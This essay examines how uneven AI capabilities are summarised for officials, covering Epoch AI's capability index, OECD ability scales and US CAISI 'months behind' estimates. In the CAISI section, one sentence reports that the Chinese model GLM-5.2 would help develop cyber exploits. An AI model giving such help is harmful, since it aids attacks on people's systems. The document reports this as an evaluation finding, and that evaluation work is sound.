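# Uneven AI capabilities and the risk of summing them up in one level

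## What a capability level is and what "jagged" means

AI systems can now do mathematics at the level of the best researchers, but they still sometimes fail at things that most people find easy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced a day later that the steps hold (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Eight months earlier, the AI researcher François Chollet had released ARC-AGI 3, a test of game-like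 puzzles that come without instructions. An average, untrained person can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems of the time failed to master any (Metz, April 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*).

An official who wants a one-line summary of how capable an AI system is might be told "level 4 out of 5" or "second in the ranking". What does that summary leave out, and does the omission lead the official to overestimate or underestimate the risk?

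### Benchmarks, levels, indices and profiles

Most such answers start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of problems the system gets right. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives two examples from mathematics. GSM-8K has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research.

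A capability level is a step on an ordered scale. The steps can have names instead of numbers. For example, one existing scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) has steps called "Emerging", "Competent" and "Expert". A composite index combines many benchmark scores into one number, often by averaging. Any report that gives one level, score or rank for a system's ability as a whole is a single-level summary. A capability profile instead gives a separate score for each ability or field.

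Suppose two invented systems are each rated from 1 to 5 in mathematics, programming, visual reasoning and memory. System A gets 5, 5, 1 and 1, and System B gets 3 in everything. Both average 3, so an index that averages the ratings gives them the same score. A system's floor is its lowest level across all the abilities considered, so A's floor is 1 and B's is 3. A also has two peaks, abilities in which it is far stronger than its own average, while B has none. Someone worried about what a very good programmer could do with bad intentions would need to tell the two systems apart, and couldn't do so from their average scores.

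Officials still need summaries, mostly because the raw evidence is unmanageable. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), describes the evidence on a new model as a non-standard array of benchmarks, safety documents, outside evaluations and public testing, which observers often make sense of with the help of individual blog posts. A full profile can be just as hard to manage. One based on psychologists' lists of human mental abilities has a readable ten to twenty entries, but one based on working skills could have 232 (the work activities in O*NET, an American government database of occupations) or about 14,000 (the skills in ESCO, the European equivalent). A minister's adviser will not read 14,000 scores, so somebody has to summarize them and decide what to leave out.

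### Where the word comes from

People noticed this unevenness long before it was called "jagged". In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and walking over a billion years, so they feel effortless to us but are very hard to rebuild. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seemed difficult only because we are still bad at it.

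This became known as Moravec's paradox, and people often repeat it as a law that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and the other way round. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these tasks out because they find them uninteresting, and the pattern appears because the remaining tasks are the ones that are hard for one and easy for the other. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a skill that machines could not learn, where performance rose sharply around 2012. His objection to the law seems worth taking seriously, but it doesn't refute the plainer observation that machines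 do some hard things well and some easy things badly.

The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. Using the AI model GPT-4, they did better on some realistic tasks and worse on another. The researchers proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside it and others outside, though the tasks are "seemingly similar in difficulty level". With Moravec's paradox, one could guess a machine's weak spots by looking for what comes naturally to people. The jagged frontier has no such pattern, and how hard a task looks is a poor guide to which side it is on.

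Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" a year later, in a social media post of 25 July 2024. The post, *Jagged Intelligence*, listed failures of the best models of the day. They took 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier", and could not tell whether two circles overlapped, although they could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultants' experiment, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the word might have come from there.

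The borrowing changed the meaning a little. The 2023 frontier was about whether AI's help made people's results at work better or worse. Karpathy's phrase is about the system by itself, which is how most people now use it. The examples also go out of date quickly. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses from 2024 had gone by April 2026, and gives a newer example. A software engineer in Sri Lanka asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they said to walk.

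### Three kinds of unevenness

People use "jagged" for at least three different properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

The most familiar kind of unevenness is between fields. For example, a system may be excellent at mathematics and poor at visual puzzles. A capability profile shows this kind directly, provided it includes the weak field.

Another gap is between a system's best performance and its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds when given the same task, or a closely similar one, again. Sayash Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in AI as Normal Technology in February 2026, call this the capability-reliability gap. The Yale Review essay describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems. In a problem about a boy picking kiwis, for instance, the remark was that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller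 than average. All the models in the study did substantially worse on such variations than on the originals. Salesforce, a software company, uses "jagged" mainly in this sense, and complains that average scores on very hard benchmarks hide unreliable work on simple tasks.

A high benchmark score can hide unreliability. If a system gets a task right nine times in ten, and each try is independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A clerk who needs the same form filled in correctly ten times a day would therefore see at least one error on most days.

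The last kind of unevenness is between short tasks and long ones. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a collection of test environments in which AI models have to run experiments to find something out, includes puzzles in group testing, where the aim is to find the faulty items in a batch by testing several at once. One model, Flash, solved all of these puzzles at the lowest of three levels, 96% at the middle level and 6% at the top level. The top level is longer than the middle one, though no single stage is harder, and older records drop out of the window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at one time.

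Some apparent weakness on long tasks may come from small chances of failure compounding. A system with a 95% chance of success at each of twenty stages finishes only about 36% of the time. A fall from 96% to 6% when earlier records are lost looks more like a memory problem. The difficulty also varies by model. Across the benchmark's whole frontier tier, Flash succeeded in 32 of 84 episodes, while a stronger model, Sol, succeeded in 71 and a reference solver in 79.

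The word "jagged" can describe several kinds of unevenness, and each needs a different response from the user. If a system is weak in one field, the user can avoid using it there. If it is unreliable, the remedy is to check its output, even in its best subject. If it fails only on long tasks, it may work well when the user splits the work into pieces.

### Why people are the yardstick

If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 40% on another, its capabilities may be uneven, or the second test may just be harder. Benchmarks have no common unit, so comparing results across them requires an outside reference. Researchers normally use a human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people, either average adults or experts.

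People's abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over a large group. Most adults are far better at recognising faces than at multiplying four-digit numbers in their heads. Morris and colleagues therefore count a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the usual human one. A model that was good at faces and bad at mental arithmetic, in the same proportions as people are, would count as smooth.

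They propose a way to calculate this. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The resulting z value is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below people on a task. One suggestion is to cap z values, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across the profile. It is 0 for a model that is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

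The paper's worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against 64.2% for people and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z is −1.02. The index for these two tasks is 1.50. Two tasks are too few to say much about the model, and the paper uses them only to show the method, but they also show how much the index depends on the choice of baseline. The human average in mathematics comes from experts. Compared with ordinary adults, the same 13.20 would look far more impressive, and the model would be rated more jagged even though it hadn't changed.

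Another reason to compare AI with people is that readers interpret results using expectations they formed about people. The 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes jaggedness as a mismatch with "expectations based on human capabilities". Those expectations are reasonable for people. Someone who can do university mathematics can almost certainly do primary-school sums. Karpathy made the same contrast in 2024, saying that in people, a lot of knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. This is why an employer can learn a good deal about a candidate from a short exam.

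Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review explains why a test score is weaker evidence of ability for an AI than for a person. Tests designed for people tacitly assume, among other things, that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had already seen the earlier problems. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but it was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. In both cases the system lacked the skill that a reader would infer from its score. Mitchell also makes a stronger claim, that in AI one skill does not predict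 similar skills as it often does in people. These examples come from older systems and support only the weaker claim that a good result is less informative about a machine than about a person, by an amount that has to be measured.

### Four views and three questions

There are four main views on what officials should get:

- One overall measure of a system's ability is good enough.
- Officials should see a profile, with a separate score for each ability.
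- The level should mark the system's floor, and its peaks should appear beside it.
- Officials should set capability thresholds, meaning defined degrees of specific dangerous abilities at which safeguards or legal duties begin.

They disagree about how uneven the strongest systems are now, whether the unevenness is shrinking as the systems improve, and what officials take a grade to mean.

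## The case for one overall measure

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. A model that is unusually good at mathematics is probably also good at programming and at questions about chemistry, and its successor will probably be better at all three. If so, an official who reads forty scores learns only a little more than one who reads a single well-made summary of them.

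Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By then the leading models get close to full marks, and the test no longer separates them. No single test covers the full range of ability from the models of 2023 to those of 2026, so comparing them requires combining many tests. A list of separate scores also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. Google released its model Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it led the field. An index that combines results from many sources leaves a company less room to choose its best ones.

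Finally, a single number is easy to understand. In May 2026, an American government body summed up a Chinese model as "about 8 months behind the frontier", which a minister can follow.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main worked-out example of such a number. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Ho and colleagues that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. The method borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical tools that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams, and treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

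In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0%, and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

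The difficulties are calculated from the overlaps between the tests that different models have taken, not set by hand. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the middle one, and a new model scores 80% on the middle one and 20% on the hard one. On this curve, a model that scores 80% is about 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 20% is about 14 points below it. The old model is therefore about 14 points below the middle benchmark and the new model is about 14 points above it, so the new model is about 28 points better, even though the two models have only one test in common.

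Real scores don't fit together so neatly. The index started with around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. A computer has to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that jointly fit all the results. Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use the model's release date, size or training cost.

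The remaining choice is the unit. The curve uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every value would not change the expected scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. This puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. On the ARC-AGI curve, those values correspond to expected scores of roughly 2% and 97%.

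A single scale for all years makes it possible to measure how fast AI is improving. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also tested the method on simulated data and could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which might give some warning if AI began to speed up its own development. Anthropic used a version that combines internal and public benchmarks in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method.

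It is less clear that a gain of 14 points is more than twice as much progress as a gain of 6. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this spacing depends on assuming a logistic curve. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem. Its larger concern is that the fit gives every benchmark a curve of the same basic shape, while people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, and the assumed shape was wrong, a real slowdown could look like steady progress.

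Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a related doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The standard tools were made for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks typically have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may cluster. These objections mostly don't affect the ranking of the models, but they do more to weaken claims about acceleration, which the index is partly meant to support.

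### How closely the scores move together

The measure gives each model a single level of capability, which Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified. This simplification matters less the better one ability predicts another.

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared them using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank in coding is nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as a second mathematics test would be. Epoch AI also reports correlations between the index and the individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, but the high median is less impressive because the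 index is made from those benchmarks.

Another approach is principal component analysis, a method for finding how many separate numbers are needed to describe a table of scores. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its mathematics score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If models that are good at one are good at the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. A model's score on the first principal component is its position on a line drawn along the length of the cloud, and this one number gives most of the information in the two scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first, and here it would separate models that are better at coding from those that are better at mathematics. With forty benchmarks the graph would have forty dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of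 the benchmark scores, and statisticians report the share of the total variance (the spread of the dots) that it captures.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so it looks like general ability rather than skill in one field. Psychologists find a similar share in people, usually 40–60% for a battery of tests, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). They call this common dimension the general factor, and IQ scores are a way of summarising it.

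The index leaves out half the variance, which is a lot. Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape and found that all but one were small enough to be noise. This supports using the index, because a profile that included the noise would be longer but no more informative. However, Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores using the most similar cases, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

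### Old models and new models in one sample

All these correlations have the same problem. They mix models from different years, and newer models are better at nearly everything.

Here is an invented example, with four models from 2023 and four from 2026:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2023 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 2023 | 25 | 20 |
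| E | 2026 | 70 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 75 | 85 |
| G | 2026 | 80 | 70 |
| H | 2026 | 85 | 80 |

The rank correlation between mathematics and coding is exactly 0 among the 2023 models and also among the 2026 models. Someone choosing between E, F, G and H would learn nothing about coding from the mathematics scores. Yet the correlation across all eight models is 0.76, because every new model beats every old one on both tests. The median correlation across all of Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks is 0.73.

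Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another, Fiction.liveBench, includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

Real scores are less extreme than the invented ones. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, estimated how much of the common factor reflects only the passage of time. He collected results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, although only 19 models had complete results on a core set of five. On those five, the first component captured 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%,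 and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

So time explains part of the common factor, but most of it remains after the correction. However, a straight line is a crude way to correct for time, and the sample includes models that were much weaker than their contemporaries. The 77% here and Epoch AI's one half don't necessarily disagree, because the general factor looks bigger when there are fewer tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. With r at 0.5, this gives 60% for five tests and 51% for forty.

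Krakauer also claims that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those released after that, when reasoning models arrived. If one number were becoming a worse summary, that would matter a great deal to officials, but the evidence is thin because the last figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

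Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. Much of this follows from arithmetic. If five tests have nearly equal weights and one subtracts what they have in common, the remainders have to add up to about zero, and their average correlation will be close to −0.25. He reports −0.24. The more interesting finding is that competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and simple word problems with short programming tasks (0.53). The models may well have two or more groups of abilities underneath the general one, but nineteen models are too few to be confident.

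### Why there is a common factor at all

Epoch AI found one more component that might be real. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and relatively bad at visual tasks and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The component is only on the border of statistical significance, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic programming.

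The post gives two possible explanations for why the scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, so raising it improves their models at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and rich companies pay to improve all of those abilities.

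Both explanations have some support in the history of AI. AlphaGo supports the contingent explanation, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models support the deep one, since they learned to predict the next word in fairly unfiltered web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is probably stronger evidence, though the post notes that such training might also generalise well.

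Benchmark scores would look nearly the same under the deep and contingent explanations, but the two have different implications for risk. If the deep explanation is right, a high overall score is a reason to worry about abilities that nobody has tested. If the contingent one is right, the score covers only what developers have chosen to work on, and a dangerous ability could be far ahead of it or far behind. One could test which is right by checking whether scores on a benchmark for something unusual follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

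### Small gaps at the top

Officials rarely need help telling a 2023 model from a 2026 one. They are more likely to compare the current leading systems, whose overall scores are close together.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied this problem with over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models, which anyone can download and modify. They found a strong and stable general factor, and a smaller separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. They then re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for things like who submitted each model and how they tuned it. The broad order held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the old and new rankings, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there. Many entries on this leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals, and none is a leading commercial system, so the exact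 figures won't carry over. It is probably still true in general that one number can sort a large field reliably and be a poor guide to which model is first.

In the same study, several tuning methods that made models better at following instructions were associated with worse results on a test of looser, story-based reasoning, which is some evidence for the contingent side.

The overall index can hide differences between the top models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. In software engineering the order is reversed, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164. Astra's best field is mathematics, at 170. A department that used the overall index to decide which of the two was better at programming would choose the wrong one.

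Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a field score by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refitting the model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. Astra's mathematics score of 170 therefore means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

The leading models of summer 2026 had 90% intervals of about 3 points either way, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie either, because some of the uncertainty is about the scale, which the two models share. The field scores use fewer benchmarks and are presumably noisier, so even the reversal in software engineering is uncertain. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.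 A defender of the single number could fairly argue that an error of five months is tolerable for most purposes.

That reply works less well for narrow systems. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model built only for designing proteins could look harmless on a general index.

A model that improves overall can also get worse at some things. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company with its own index, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored about 90 points higher on long office tasks, on a chess-style rating scale, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. But Astra presented its office work less well than Sol, which still led all other models on that measure.

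### Weaknesses that all the models share

A more basic limit is that these correlations compare models with one another, so they can't show how jagged a model's abilities are relative to people's.

Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 on visual puzzles, while ordinary adults score 20 in mathematics and 95 on the puzzles. The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to show which model is better. But every model is also extremely jagged, far ahead of people in mathematics and far behind them on the puzzles. A strong general factor therefore cannot show that AI systems' abilities are even. Epoch AI's field scores have the same limit, because the method scales them all to the level of the general index. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering show that its lead over other models is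 bigger in mathematics, but not how it compares with a human professional in either field.

The problem with a single scale is clearer when it includes people. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. A single-number version of the index includes human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, but it works only if it leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy and on which AI looks weakest.

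A version from August 2026 has four scales instead of one, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. It predicts scores that were left out of the fit much better than the single scale does. On scientific knowledge, the best models are above every human group. On abstract puzzles, they are probably above the average person but still below experts.

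The four-scale version also has problems. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, and repeated runs gave different answers until its builders assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles. Existing data seem good enough to reject a single scale that includes people, but not yet to determine the details of a better one.

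### Government figures for "months behind"

At least one government evaluator publishes an overall figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests leading models from the United States and China. CAISI (2026) concluded that the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months".

CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's. It assigns a difficulty δ to each individual task and a capability θ to each model. The chance of success is the same logistic curve applied to θ − δ, but without a slope, so every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI weights five fields equally, as well as the benchmarks within each field. It converts the result into a chess-style rating, on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the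 comparison, got 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high.

CAISI estimates how many months a Chinese model lags behind by plotting the ratings of the best models against their release dates and looking for the American model that matches the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about 8 months earlier.

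Epoch AI's index gives almost the same result, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149 and GPT-5 at 150. The two evaluators share several benchmarks, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the statistical details have little effect on the overall figure. The choice of tests matters a lot, since DeepSeek's own report used different benchmarks, and on those the model was about level with American models only 2 months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Epoch AI says some evidence suggests that developers of open models tune them to popular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do, which could explain the difference.

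CAISI also published the separate results, and they are much less uniform than "8 months" implies:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
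| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

The two models are almost level in mathematics, though this may be partly because both score close to full marks. In cybersecurity, the American model solved more than twice as many tasks. The gap also differs between the two software engineering benchmarks, and is larger on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The overall figure of "8 months" would understate the gap for an official worried about hacking and overstate it for one worried about scientific competition.

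Later CAISI reports keep the overall chart but add other findings. The assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also reports separately on safeguards, and CAISI found that the model would help develop cyber exploits. For Kimi K3, CAISI estimated cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and warned that the margin of error was larger than for other models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a lag behind closed models for only one field, cybersecurity. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. The 4-to-7-month figure comes mainly from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap is somewhat longer when a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated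 network.

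## The case for a profile of separate abilities

An education ministry considering AI tutors wants to know how well AI explains things and whether it notices when a child is confused. A factory inspector cares about sight and grip, and a hospital manager may care about all four. An overall score doesn't help any of them much, because a system can score high overall and still be very poor at the ability they need. Supporters of capability profiles conclude that officials should see a separate rating for each ability and decide for themselves how much each one matters.

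The main attempt to build such a profile for officials comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-old pupils. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the OECD rates abilities instead of tasks. Economists who study automation usually split jobs into tasks, but a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of them, and a single task often needs several skills that AI affects differently. Basic abilities are few enough to list on a page. Human abilities also change very slowly, so a scale based on them should still make sense after AI systems reach top scores on today's benchmarks.

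### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The indicators cover nine abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 is for problems AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 means AI can do everything people can do with that ability.

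The manipulation scale, which covers handling objects, shows how the levels work. A level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases. At level 2 it can pick up toy blocks from a table, at level 3 it can set the table for a meal, and at level 4 it can unload a dishwasher. A level 5 robot can help someone get dressed. The manager of a care home could use this scale without knowing anything about AI.

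AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which its performance is "robust and reliable". A robot that only sometimes sets a table successfully therefore stays at level 2. This seems a good rule for officials, since benchmark scores often hide unreliability. The raters used test results where they could find them. Social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, so experts had to use their own judgement where tests were lacking.

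The OECD fixed these ratings in November 2024:

| Ability | Rating | Example of a task at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Scoring essays |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recognising individual people |
| Problem solving | 2 | Engineering problems stated in technical terms |
| Creativity | 3 | Winning video games with unexpected strategies |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking | 2–3 | Doing the weekly shopping on a limited budget |
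| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Summarising information |
| Vision | 3 | Facial recognition |
| Manipulation | 2 | Putting toy blocks in a box |
| Robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world) | 2 | Picking fruit |

A profile of nine ratings is easy to read but can still mislead. The OECD accepts that language models have uneven abilities, yet every rating in its profile is 2 or 3. An official who saw only the numbers could reasonably conclude that AI was mediocre at everything. The profile looks flat partly because each scale has only five levels, and partly because each level combines several different things.

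### What one level can hide

A level for one ability can hide differences, just as an overall score does. The social interaction scale has seven dimensions, including social memory, having a body, and reading other people's behaviour. The OECD puts both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and some social perception, but is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems. A nursing home looking for a companion for its residents and a company looking for help with customer complaints would see level 2 for both products.

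The problem-solving scale has a similar difficulty. The raters thought language models could handle problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but could only solve kinds of problems closer to level 1. They rated older planning programs level 2, although these programs are superhuman in narrow areas such as logistics.

The ratings also describe the state of the art, not any particular system. For the vision scale, the raters sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4, and none was at level 5. Vision was rated 3 because that was the highest level at which robust systems existed, even though level 2 was the most common in the sample. The evidence for level 3 in creativity includes AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, but most generative systems still struggled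 to produce anything surprising.

Together, the nine ratings describe a machine that nobody has built, with a chatbot's command of language and an industrial robot's arms. This doesn't matter much for work that needs only one ability, but for nursing, which needs most of them at once, the profile makes AI look more capable than any system a hospital could buy. The OECD does warn that it may be hard to combine abilities from narrow applications in one general system.

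Comparing the rows is also risky. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 in language and a 3 in vision may be at different distances from human performance. The OECD lists this as something it wants to improve. The OECD's written descriptions cover most of these problems, so a careful reader would not be misled, but the people who most need a profile are probably the least likely to read beyond the table.

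### The missing update

Expert ratings also go out of date. The OECD planned to publish its first update at the beginning of 2026 and to start monthly surveys of an expert panel that year. The update doesn't seem to have appeared. In the summer of 2026, the home page of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed no ratings newer than those from November 2024, and the OECD still presented the indicators as a beta.

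The ratings date from two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The raters wrote that language models lacked advanced reasoning and were "brittle" at solving problems. Models have improved quickly since then.

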